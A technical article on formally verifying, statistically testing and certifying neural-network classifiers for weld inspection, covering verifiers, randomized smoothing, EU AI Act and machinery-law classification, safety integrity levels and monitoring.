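A neural network also computes weighted sums, but between them it applies functions that are not straight lines. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(v) = max(0, v)

As brightness changes, the score now follows a line with bends. It can be positive at both ends of a range and negative somewhere in between, so checking only the ends no longer proves that the prediction stays the same across the range.

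PyRAT, a verification program from CEA-List, sends a whole set of images through the network at once. After each layer, it calculates a set that is certain to contain every possible result (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). If all the scores in the final set give the same answer, the prediction cannot change for any image in the original set.

Here is an invented network with two ReLUs, for offsets from −20 to 20:

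h₁ = ReLU(b + 10)

h₂ = ReLU(b − 10)

score = 26 − h₁ + h₂

The simplest method keeps a separate interval for each number. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 30 and h₂ between 0 and 10, so the score cannot be lower than 26 − 30 + 0 = −4. This bound is valid but loose, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent although both depend on b. When h₁ is 30, b must be 20, so h₂ is 10 and the score is 6.

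PyRAT can also use zonotopes, sets that express each number as a sum of shared unknowns and so preserve such connections. A ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, from l to u, lies between two parallel lines:

a × v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ a × v + d, where a = u/(u − l) and d = −u × l/(u − l)

The value of a is 0.75 for h₁ and 0.25 for h₂, and d is 7.5 for both. Together, these lines mean the score is at least 8.5 − 0.5b, which is −1.5 at worst. This bound is tighter than −4 but still negative, so the program splits the range of b in half and analyses each half separately, which is called branch and bound.

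| Method | Range of b | Score is at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −20 to 20 | −4 | undecided |
| Zonotope | −20 to 20 | −1.5 | undecided |
| Zonotope, lower half | −20 to 0 | 16 | proved |
| Zonotope, upper half | 0 to 20 | 1 | proved |

The two halves together prove that the score stays positive. Its true minimum is 6, so the final bound is still cautious.

Exact solvers find the true minimum by considering two cases for each ReLU, off (it outputs zero) and on (it passes its input through). *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes one such solver. In the example, the score is 26 when both ReLUs are off, 16 − b when only h₁ is on, and 6 when both are on. If n ReLUs could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, although many turn out to be impossible. Lemesle and colleagues note that exact calculation for such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays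 fast in the worst case as the network grows.

A verification program can return three kinds of result:

- Proved: no permitted change alters the answer.
- Refuted: the program has found a permitted change that alters the answer, and returns it as a counterexample.
- Undecided: the bounds were too loose, or the time ran out.

Many programs label a proved case "UNSAT" and a refuted one "SAT", because they search for a counterexample and report whether one exists. An engineer who reads "SAT" as "satisfactory" would get the result backwards. An undecided result should count as neither a pass nor a failure. The invented network, for example, was safe even though the first two attempts could not prove it.

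As in metamorphic testing, the engineer can choose to forbid only a change from KO to OK. For a defective weld, the engineer then only needs to prove that OK never gets the highest score.

### Blur as a single number

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so a simple offset or factor cannot represent it. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, still manage to describe it with one number, the strength z. At z = 0 the blur kernel leaves the photograph unchanged, at z = 1 it applies the full blur, and in between each weight changes in a straight line. For a horizontal streak of three pixels, the kernel is

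(z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3)

Convolution is a weighted sum, so every pixel of the blurred image is also a straight-line function of z. If a one-pixel-wide crack has a brightness of 150 and the metal around it 200, the crack pixel becomes 150 + 33.3z and the pixel on either side becomes 200 − 16.7z. At full strength (z = 1), all three are 183.3. An extra layer in front of the network can compute these values exactly, with z as its only input.

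An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed covered every possible kernel of a given size by letting each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. In this example, all three pixels could take any value from 150 to 200. If all three were 200, the image would show sound metal, so a classifier that finds the crack could never pass. Brückner and Lomuscio report that the earlier method verified between 0% and 30% of images on small classifiers, even with the smallest kernel, and none on the networks in their comparison. Brückner and Lomuscio's own method proved most cases with small kernels and weak blur, and some with large kernels.

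The strength z sets how much of the blurred image is mixed into the sharp one, while the kernel sets the length of the streak. With an 11-pixel kernel and z at 0.5, a half-strength sharp image is added to a half-strength 11-pixel smear, which looks different from a 5-pixel streak. A proof for the 11-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover a line that shakes less. The engineer has to repeat the proof for shorter streaks and other directions, or give the verifier several strengths at once, which makes verification harder. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* proposes a method for blur combined with independent pixel noise, which a shaking line under a dim lamp would produce.

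### Why rotation is harder

A rotated pixel's value changes nonlinearly with the angle. The value is interpolated from the four pixels around a point in the original photograph. As the angle changes, that point moves along an arc, and the interpolation formula changes whenever the point enters a new square of four pixels. Over Renault's range of −10 to 10 degrees, a point at the side edge of a full-HD image travels about 335 pixels, and the value rises and falls as the point crosses scratches and highlights.

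A verifier therefore needs lines that enclose this curve. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) obtains them by sampling angles and using a Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how fast a value can change. Suppose a pixel is 150 at 1.0 degrees and 152 at 1.1 degrees, and cannot change by more than 100 levels per degree. Its value at any angle in that range must be between 146 and 156. Narrow enclosures require many short ranges of angle, and photographs with more texture need more of them.

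The experiments in that paper use CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, so they provide little evidence about full-HD images of brushed metal. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of perspective, such as when a flat part tips towards the camera.

### The Airbus runway classifier

The closest detailed industrial case comes from aviation. Airbus was developing a classifier to help pilots notice objects while an aircraft taxis. It labels each image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. Elboher and colleagues, who include Airbus researchers, used Marabou to verify a prototype that has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. The prototype classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the verification covered only those images. Airbus does not intend to use this version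 in its products.

For each image there were 30 combinations of brightness and noise limits, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The brightness offset could be up to 0.5 in either direction, and noise could change each pixel independently by up to 0.2. Checking every combination separately would have been slow, but a proof for a wide range also covers every narrower range inside it, and a counterexample in a narrow range also lies in every wider range that contains it. On a grid of the two limits, the boundary between proved and refuted combinations is therefore a staircase, and the program only has to check the combinations along it.

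In this way, Elboher and colleagues deduced 59% of the results without calling the verifier. They still needed 13,231 calls for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the limit of 80 hours per image. By comparison, a binary search gave 62% of the results without a call. The method would also suit a weld classifier if each wider range contains the narrower ones.

| Largest change permitted | Images | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
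|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness ±0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast ±40% | 1,145 | 942 | 203 | 0 |
| Contrast ±90% | 1,145 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise ±0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise ±0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. This follows partly from the definitions, because the box for noise of ±0.1 contains every brightness change of ±0.1 and a vast number of other images. The verifier also searches for the worst pattern of noise, which a camera sensor would almost never produce by chance, so the 829 refuted images are not evidence that a noisy camera would cause 829 errors.

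The brightness results are closer to something a factory could use, but their formula has no clipping. The mean pixel value in the contrast test was about 0.26, so an offset of −0.5 would push a typical pixel well below zero, where no stored photograph can go. A weld team could include clipping with two more ReLUs per pixel:

clip(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 255)

This would add 2,048 ReLUs for a 32 × 32 image and more than four million for a full-HD greyscale photograph.

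The percentage of images proved also depends on which images are included in the total. The 958 images proved at ±0.5 are 87% of those analysed but only 71% of the whole test set, which includes images the classifier got wrong. A weld team would again need a separate figure for defective welds.

On this network, proofs for brightness alone, which cover a smaller set of images, took 70 to 84 seconds on average, compared with about half an hour for noise of ±0.1.

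### How large a network can be

Adding a few unknown numbers can make verification much harder. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified part of an airborne system that looks for new wildfires in infrared images. Its small network has about 92,000 parameters and takes two frames of 25 × 25 pixels as input. They first asked whether making a fire stronger, up to twice its original intensity, could ever lower the network's score below its starting value. This question has one unknown number, the fire's intensity, and the verifier answered it for all 2,011 images in under five minutes each. It proved that the score could not fall below its starting value for 1,134 images and found that it could for the other 877.

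Finding that 44% of cases failed such a reasonable requirement is useful in itself. A weld team could similarly check whether darkening a crack can ever lower the KO score.

The second requirement was that the network should detect a fire for every permitted combination of blur width, intensity and position within a pixel, a total of four unknown numbers. With a limit of four hours per image on a graphics processor, the verifier proved 548 cases, refuted 212 and left 1,251 undecided. (The paper gives the number of images as both 1,698 and 2,011, but the results add up to 2,011.) Finding a counterexample took 44 seconds on average, and completing a proof took more than two hours. A run is therefore likely to produce a series of failures quickly and then no results for a long time, which doesn't mean that most of the remaining cases will fail.

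Refaeli and colleagues also had to replace the manufacturer's blur formula with a small neural network, because the verifier could not handle the original. In tests, the formula and its replacement differed by less than the sensor's noise, but strictly the proofs apply only to the replacement.

The largest networks that researchers currently try to verify appear in an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the contest's tasks, some of which are shown here.

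| Task | Network parameters | Unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |

These are the sizes of the problems set, not necessarily of those solved. Some VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel change. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 task removed images that a basic method could verify, so success rates on the rest would understate what is possible on unfiltered images.

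The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same design as ResNet-18, which Chen and Zeng used on the Renault photographs. But CIFAR-100 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and applying the same weights to a larger photograph produces more ReLUs to analyse. The image generators are a closer match in another respect, because a weld query about brightness and blur also has only a few unknown inputs, whatever the size of the photograph. Verifying a full-sized weld classifier against changes in brightness alone therefore looks worth attempting, but the wildfire results are discouraging for brightness, blur and rotation together.

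### Checking the verifier

A verification program can contain errors. The contest gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one of its tasks is there to expose faulty verifiers. In 2026, second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its score suggests that it works well, but a factory that relies on a proof would want some independent check of it.

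Rounding is a subtler problem, because a proof usually treats numbers as exact, whereas a computer rounds after each operation. PyRAT can allow for this by always rounding in the least favourable direction, but only on an ordinary processor, and large networks need a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues describe borderline counterexamples that count as valid or invalid depending on how a computer carries out the network's calculations. Rounding hardly matters for a weld whose score stays well above zero throughout the range, and an engineer can require such a margin.

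Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that produces a proof along with its answer. A separate, much simpler program could then check each step of the proof.

### Guarantees from a majority vote

Randomized smoothing avoids the size limits because it uses only the network's outputs. A program makes many randomly perturbed copies of a photograph, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Li and colleagues developed this idea for brightness, contrast, blur, rotation and other transformations. The guarantee applies to the most common answer and not to the original network's answer for a single photograph, so the factory has to classify many perturbed copies of every photograph in production.

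Suppose the program adds random brightness offsets that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the network answers KO on a share p of all such copies. With two possible answers, the vote then remains KO for every offset b that satisfies

|b| < s × Φ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. If s is 30 grey levels and p is 90%, the radius is 38 grey levels.

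The formula follows from a worst case. Darkening the photograph by b shifts the whole bell curve of offsets by b. The most damaging arrangement would be for all the offsets that produce OK to lie together at the dark end of the curve. Even then, the share of KO answers falls to one half only after a shift of Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. If there are more than two answers, the radius is

(s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

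where p₁ is a lower limit for the share of the most common answer and p₂ an upper limit for the runner-up.

The program has to estimate these shares from a finite number of copies. If all of 1,000 copies are classified as KO, then p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 74 levels. If all of only 100 copies are classified as KO, the radius is 45 levels. At this level of confidence, up to about one guarantee in a thousand may be false. An exact proof avoids this risk. Classifying 1,000 copies would also take 83 seconds at Renault's minimum speed of 12 classifications per second.

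The formula requires that two perturbations in a row amount to one perturbation of the same kind. Brightness offsets of 10 and 20 make an offset of 30, and two Gaussian blurs make a wider Gaussian blur. Li and colleagues call such transformations "resolvable". They found that for Gaussian blur, drawing the random strengths from an exponential distribution works better than drawing them from a bell curve. Clipping breaks the rule because an offset of −80 does not restore a highlight that an offset of +80 has clipped. Motion blur also breaks it, because two 10-pixel streaks combine into a smear that is heavier in the middle instead of a longer, even streak.

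Rotation also breaks it, because each turn interpolates the pixels again. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles and calculate an upper limit on how much the image at any angle in between can differ from the nearest sample. If they can then show, using smoothing with pixel noise, that a difference of that size cannot change the vote at any sampled angle, the guarantee covers the whole range.

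This method guaranteed a correct classification for 30.4% of ImageNet photographs at every angle up to 30 degrees in either direction. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, 45.0% to 47.3% were classified correctly at all 31 angles tried. The two results come from different networks, which may explain some of the gap. Some photographs may also be misclassified between the tested angles, and the method may be unable to prove that others are classified correctly throughout the range.

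Smoothing can also lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. If random blur hides a fine crack in 60% of the copies, the majority answer is "OK", even though the crack was clearly visible in the original. The formula would then certify the missed defect as stable. A smaller spread of blur keeps more cracks visible but shortens the certified radius, so a factory would have to choose the spread by counting missed defects among real defective welds.

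### The real lamp and tomorrow's weld

Each of these guarantees applies to one photograph. If a verifier proves that all 100 defective welds in a test set stay classified as KO under a range of brightness changes, up to 3% of future defective welds could still lack this property, at 95% confidence. A plain test with 100 correct answers leaves the same uncertainty about future welds, but it checks only selected brightness levels, whereas the proof covers every level in the range.

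The guarantee also depends on the formula for the disturbance. For a lamp that dims on one side, engineers can let the offset vary across the image:

b(x, y) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y

There are now three unknown numbers, and each pixel is still a linear function of them. Brückner and Lomuscio mention earlier work that verified networks against similar uneven lighting. No formula this simple describes a highlight that jumps across polished metal when the part turns.

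For dimming, an engineer can photograph a weld under normal and reduced light and find the brightness offset that best turns the first picture into the second. If the remaining difference at every pixel is at most, say, 13 grey levels, a proof that covers this offset plus noise of up to 13 levels also covers the real dimmed photograph. The front layer for brightness allows this combination, but the noise means the proof must again allow every pixel its own range of values. On the Airbus network, 13 levels correspond to noise of about 0.05. With that much noise and brightness changes of up to 0.1, the number of proved images fell from 1,073 to 194.

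## What robustness results contribute to safety certification

Certification covers more than a robustness test or proof, which describes only how a classifier handles certain photographs. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) defines certification as an outside auditor's assurance that a product, service or process meets given requirements. Many of these requirements come from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission. The requirements for a factory camera depend largely on what happens when it fails.

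### Three cameras in one factory

A factory could use the same kind of neural network, with the same accuracy, in three cameras whose failures have different consequences. The first sorts out covers with scratched paint, and a failure only costs money. The second checks load-bearing welds on car parts, such as the rear axles at a Renault plant, and a failure may injure a driver months later. The third stops a press when a hand comes near, and a failure can injure a worker within a second.

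ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, defines a "safety function" as a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. Only the hand detector performs one. If the weld camera misses a crack, the welding robot doesn't become more dangerous to the people beside it.

The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 also ties the term to protective measures that reduce a machine's risks, so it leads to the same result. It will apply from 20 January 2027, and machines placed on the market before then must comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that manufacturers will at no point be able to choose between the old and new rules.

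The EU's AI Act has its own definition of "safety component", which changed on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The term now means a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function for it, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A new paragraph excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of certain tasks, including quality control, but the next paragraph lifts that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

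The hand detector clearly falls within this definition, and the cosmetic camera clearly falls outside it. The weld camera is harder to place because it does quality control for a safety reason. According to recital 7 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a safety function must be part of the provider's intended purpose. Under that test alone, a supplier could avoid the definition by describing a weld classifier as a productivity tool. The paragraph on dangerous failures prevents this, and it is binding, whereas a recital only guides interpretation.

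Even so, the weld camera is probably not "high-risk", the category with the strictest duties for permitted AI systems. Article 6(1) of the Act applies only if the AI system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. The classifier stays in the factory, so it is hard to call it a component of the car. It is a component of the inspection station, but an ordinary inspection station does not need an outside assessment.

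The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may eventually help determine whether an inspection classifier is a safety component. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, only the AI Act's definition of a safety component counts for Article 6(1). An engineer therefore cannot rely on the definition in the Machinery Regulation.

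| | Cosmetic camera | Weld camera | Hand detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function of a machine | no | no | yes |
| Safety component under the AI Act | no | arguable | yes |
| High-risk under the AI Act | no | probably not | probably |
| Article 15 applies directly | no | probably not | no |

The last row concerns the AI Act's article on robustness, which probably applies directly to none of the three cameras.

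### Article 15 and the move of machinery

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. Redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, is one way to achieve this. The article sets no maximum error rate and lists no perturbations, so whether a classifier that tolerates a rotation of 10 degrees is robust enough depends on the product.

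The Omnibus left this article unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Recital 40 gives missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply to products in Section B, which has always included cars, only through the law on each kind of product. The Commission must therefore add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it.

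Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* sets out the objections of the European Trade Union Confederation. The confederation argues that AI in machines has no equivalent rules of its own until the new requirements arrive, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry over the old ones. The first objection is weaker than the second because the high-risk requirements for products did not yet apply when the Omnibus moved machinery, and the Machinery Regulation already has some relevant provisions. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) lists rules on cybersecurity and a requirement that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within defined limits as they learn.

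The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". Gowling WLG concludes that any machine using machine learning for a safety function will need one. But engineers usually freeze a network's weights after training, and a frozen network may not count as "self-evolving". If this narrower reading is right, a frozen hand detector might avoid the mandatory assessment, and perhaps the high-risk category that depends on it. A manufacturer should settle this with an assessment body before designing the tests.

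In the meantime, if a manufacturer follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act, its machine is presumed to meet the matching requirements. But according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of these standards, on quality management, has been published, and the rest are still in development.

### What the technical standards offer

Other standards deal with robustness but do not bring that legal presumption. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, published in 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods, including how to state a property and the set of inputs for which it must hold. A third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in 2025. The series helps an engineer run and report an assessment, but it does not set the share of cracks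 a weld classifier may miss.

Awadid and Robert, citing the 2021 report, define robustness as keeping the same level of performance "under any circumstances". No camera-based inspection system can do this, since it fails when its lens is covered. The definition becomes testable only when an engineer replaces "any circumstances" with an operational design domain and states how far performance may drop within that domain.

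ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in functional safety, the engineering of control systems whose failure can hurt people. It sorts applications by how an AI system affects a safety function. The hand detector would be in the most demanding group because its output directly triggers the stop. The cosmetic camera would be in the least demanding group if the factory keeps it separate from the safety controls.

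The report also sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety methods cover them. Engineers can develop some with current functional-safety standards alone. A second group, which probably includes most image classifiers, needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods exists for a third. The recommended measures include ordinary software that supervises the AI system, redundant channels and a safe state to fall back on.

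TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements that an auditor could check. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, to turn much of this guidance into requirements. It was still a draft in 2025, and engineers can check its current status in the ISO catalogue before relying on it. An auditor can already use IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, and its counterparts for machines, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849.

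### The argument behind a certificate

The weld camera has no dedicated safety standard, but Renault or an outside auditor would still need a reasoned case before letting it approve welds. The table lists what that case must establish.

| Premise | Main evidence | Contribution of robustness results |
|---|---|---|
| A missed crack can injure someone | strength calculations, records of failures | none |
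| The station stays within its operating range | logs of brightness, blur and position | shows what range the classifier tolerates |
| A miss rate below r is acceptable | risk analysis | none |
| The classifier's miss rate is below r | random sample of defective welds | estimates for rare conditions |
| The station detects when it leaves the range | tests of the monitor | settings for the alarm |
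| The operator catches defects sent for review | tests of the operators | examples of hard photographs |

Robustness results are relevant to most of these premises but don't establish any of them on their own. Even the premise about the operating range also needs records from the station, because a sweep can show that the classifier still finds cracks at 10 pixels of motion blur, but not that blur at the station stays below 10 pixels.

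The procedure that Awadid and Robert describe makes it easy to confuse the range of conditions a classifier tolerates with the range it must tolerate at its station. If the classifier slightly exceeds the permitted deviation, the tester may reduce the perturbation until the classifier passes. This is a good way to find the classifier's limits. But if conditions at the station vary more than the reduced perturbation, the classifier has still failed, and the factory has to improve it or reduce the variation on the line.

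The acceptable miss rate r comes from outside the image tests. One way to calculate it is

share of welds that break = d × r × b

where d is the share of welds that are defective and b is the share of missed defects that later break dangerously. Suppose the factory accepts one dangerous break per million welds. With d at 2.2%, as in the Renault competition, and an invented b of 1%, r is about 0.45%. If one missed defect in ten breaks, r is only 0.045%. The required miss rate therefore depends directly on a number that metallurgists have to supply, and an error in b can outweigh any improvement in the classifier.

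This r is a different quantity from the 0.66% limit for welds marked OK, which balances costs without stating a tolerable risk of injury.

### How many defective parts a test needs

If a classifier's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent defective parts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A perfect result is therefore possible even when p is well above zero. To find the highest miss rate that such a result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

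p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the classifier catches all of 100 defective welds, the engineer can claim a miss rate of at most 3%. The next table gives the approximate number of defective parts needed to claim lower miss rates.

| Miss rate to support | Parts needed with no misses | Parts needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 160 |
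| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Supporting the r of 0.45% from the previous example would require testing about 660 defective welds with no misses. The Renault competition's set has only 500. The foundation's larger set has about 1,600, enough to support 0.19% if the classifier missed none, nobody used any of them for training, and every photograph showed a different weld. The better of Chen and Zeng's two networks missed 9 of 100 defective welds, which supports a claim that it misses at most about 15%.

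The sample also has to represent the cases the claim covers. If only 20 of the defective welds have hairline cracks and the classifier catches them all, the miss rate for hairline cracks could still be 14%. A classifier could pass a test in which the defects are mostly large holes, then fail at a station where hairline cracks are common.

Altered copies of photographs do not make up for a shortage of cracked welds to test on. If an engineer makes 50 blurred, darkened or rotated copies of each of 100 photographs of cracked welds, and the classifier gets all 5,000 right, treating the copies as independent parts would give an upper limit of 0.06% on the miss rate. But the 5,000 images show only 100 different cracks. If the classifier cannot detect a type of crack that none of the 100 welds has, testing it on the copies will not reveal the failure.

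Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. For m parts with k copies each, it is

m × k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors on copies of the same part. If ρ is 1, the 5,000 copies count as 100 parts, and if ρ is 0.5 they count as 196. A test without any errors gives no way to estimate ρ, so the safe choice is to count parts.

Real photographs may not be independent test cases either. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a Renault station for rear axles where several cameras photograph each weld from different angles. Three pictures of the same cracked weld show only one defective part. Welds from the same shift can also resemble one another, because a badly adjusted robot may make the same fault repeatedly.

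Repeated testing weakens the evidence from a passed test. A classifier with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of catching all of 100 defective welds. If a developer submits ten classifiers with this miss rate, each tested on a fresh set of 100 defective welds, the chance that at least one catches them all is nearly 40%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many attempts the developer made before passing.

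### Comparison with safety integrity levels

Functional-safety standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each higher level permits a lower failure rate. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists the approximate rates in IEC 61508, measured in failures per hour or, for functions that are rarely needed, failures per use. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating these rates by statistics alone would require the following amounts of testing without a failure.

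| Level | Failures per hour | Test time needed | Failures per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) a classifier appears to reach depends on whether its failures are measured per use or per hour. In IEC 61508, the per-use scale is for functions needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. A weld classifier with a miss rate just under 1% appears to reach SIL 2 on that scale, but a station that checks 10,000 welds a day, 2.2% of them defective, receives 220 defective welds a day. At a 1% miss rate, it passes about two of them a day, or 0.09 an hour, which is about 9,000 times the per-hour limit for SIL 1.

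The weld camera has no safety function as the standard defines it, so it needs no SIL and the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The hand detector does need a SIL. If a risk analysis calls for SIL 2 and workers reach towards the press ten times an hour, the detector may miss at most one reach in ten million. A test to show this would need 30 million reaches without a miss. A robot with a dummy hand, making one reach every ten seconds without stopping, would take nine and a half years. The reaches would not be independent, because they would all use the same hand.

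Lohn makes a similar calculation for a classifier that processes ten images a second. To fail less than once in a thousand hours, the least strict failure rate specified in aviation, the classifier would need an accuracy of 99.999997%. This is too strict if a single wrong image does no harm, as could be the case for a press that stops when the classifier detects a glove in any one of several successive frames. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a classifier that misses a glove in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

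The SIL rates were also designed for electronic parts that break at random. Engineers normally control software faults through careful development, and Lohn quotes two safety standards that reject or discourage assigning probabilities to such faults. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer for the same image, so its failure rate depends on which images arrive. A fading lamp can raise that rate a hundredfold without any change in the network.

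### Monitoring and human review

Since the failure rate depends on the images, a test result remains valid only while the station produces images like those in the test. Kaakai and Raffi built a monitor for brightness and blur at the Renault station. To set its limits, they altered photographs progressively and looked for the point where the classifier's F1 score dropped sharply. This is the most direct use of a severity sweep in a safety case, because the result determines when the monitor raises an alarm.

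LNE, a French public testing laboratory, independently evaluated the monitor on 11,000 randomly selected images with various levels of disturbance. LNE counted an alarm as justified if the disturbance was medium or strong.

| Disturbance | Disturbed images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 68% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 68% |
| Too dark | 99% | 79% |
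| Too bright | 100% | 75% |

Kaakai and Raffi consider the detection rates good but the false alarms too frequent. In the vertical blur test, the monitor flagged about 42% of the usable images when half of all images were disturbed, and about 11% when a fifth were. These false alarms could be a serious obstacle because most images in production are usable, so the operator could receive a large share of the factory's good welds.

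LNE's detection rates also measure only whether the monitor recognised bad images, which is narrower than safety. Kaakai and Raffi justify the emphasis on detection by the danger of passing a bad weld, but the monitor would not raise an alarm if the classifier missed a crack in a sharp, well-lit photograph.

According to Kaakai and Raffi, a single wrong answer rarely leads to an accident because engineers design systems without single points of failure, and errors that persist are more dangerous. This is reasonable where an operator still looks at every weld. Renault, however, intends the classifier to clear welds by itself, which saves labour but removes the operator's check on those welds. Unless the factory adds another inspection, no later check can catch an error before it causes harm.

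A random audit can restore some protection. Suppose the operator also checks 100 of the roughly 10,000 welds marked OK each day. With 2.2% of welds defective and a miss rate of 3%, the operator would find a missed defect about once every 15 days. If strong blur raised the miss rate to 82%, as in the invented sweep described earlier, the operator would find nearly two a day. The audit would reveal an increase that large within about a day, but a rise from 3% to 6% could go unnoticed for months.

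The operator can also miss defects. Kaakai and Raffi note that attention may decline when nearly every weld is good, which is one of Renault's reasons for developing the classifier. An operator who sees the same blurred photograph as the classifier may miss the same crack. Human review is most useful when the operator can look at the weld directly, and the factory should measure how many known defects the operator catches before relying on the review in the safety case.

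### Random samples or system design

Experts disagree about which part of this argument should matter most. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that statistical testing should be the mandatory core of every conformity assessment. One of them works for TÜV Austria, a certification company. They criticised a draft of the AI Act for demanding a great deal of paperwork without setting any testable level of quality, and Article 15 of the final Act still sets no such level.

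They call for a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance derived from a risk analysis, and a test on independent random samples from that domain. The definition has to describe how to draw another sample. For the weld camera, it might be "a weld chosen at random from those made on line 3, photographed by the installed camera under a lamp that meets the maintenance limits". "Images with acceptable blur" would be too vague, because two people following it could collect quite different photographs.

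Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification. Once certificates depend on a fixed set, developers will learn which of its images cause trouble, and that information will leak into training. They want testers to draw the samples independently of the training process. By this standard, the public Renault photographs are suitable for research but not for product certification.

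Nobody can predict from the training procedure what a network with millions of weights will do. It may fail on an image that lies between several it gets right, and only measurement can show how often this happens. A random sample of 300 defective welds will probably contain none from a condition that occurs once in a thousand, so engineers have to create that condition in a robustness test. Testers may sample critical conditions more heavily and correct the result for their true frequency, if a mathematical argument supports the correction.

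At Renault such a test is feasible because an operator already inspects every weld. The factory could run the classifier in the background and compare its answers with the operator's. At 10,000 welds a day, it would collect 3,000 defective ones in about two weeks. The comparison would not reveal cracks that both the operator and the classifier miss, so the factory would also have to cut open or scan a sample of the welds that both accepted.

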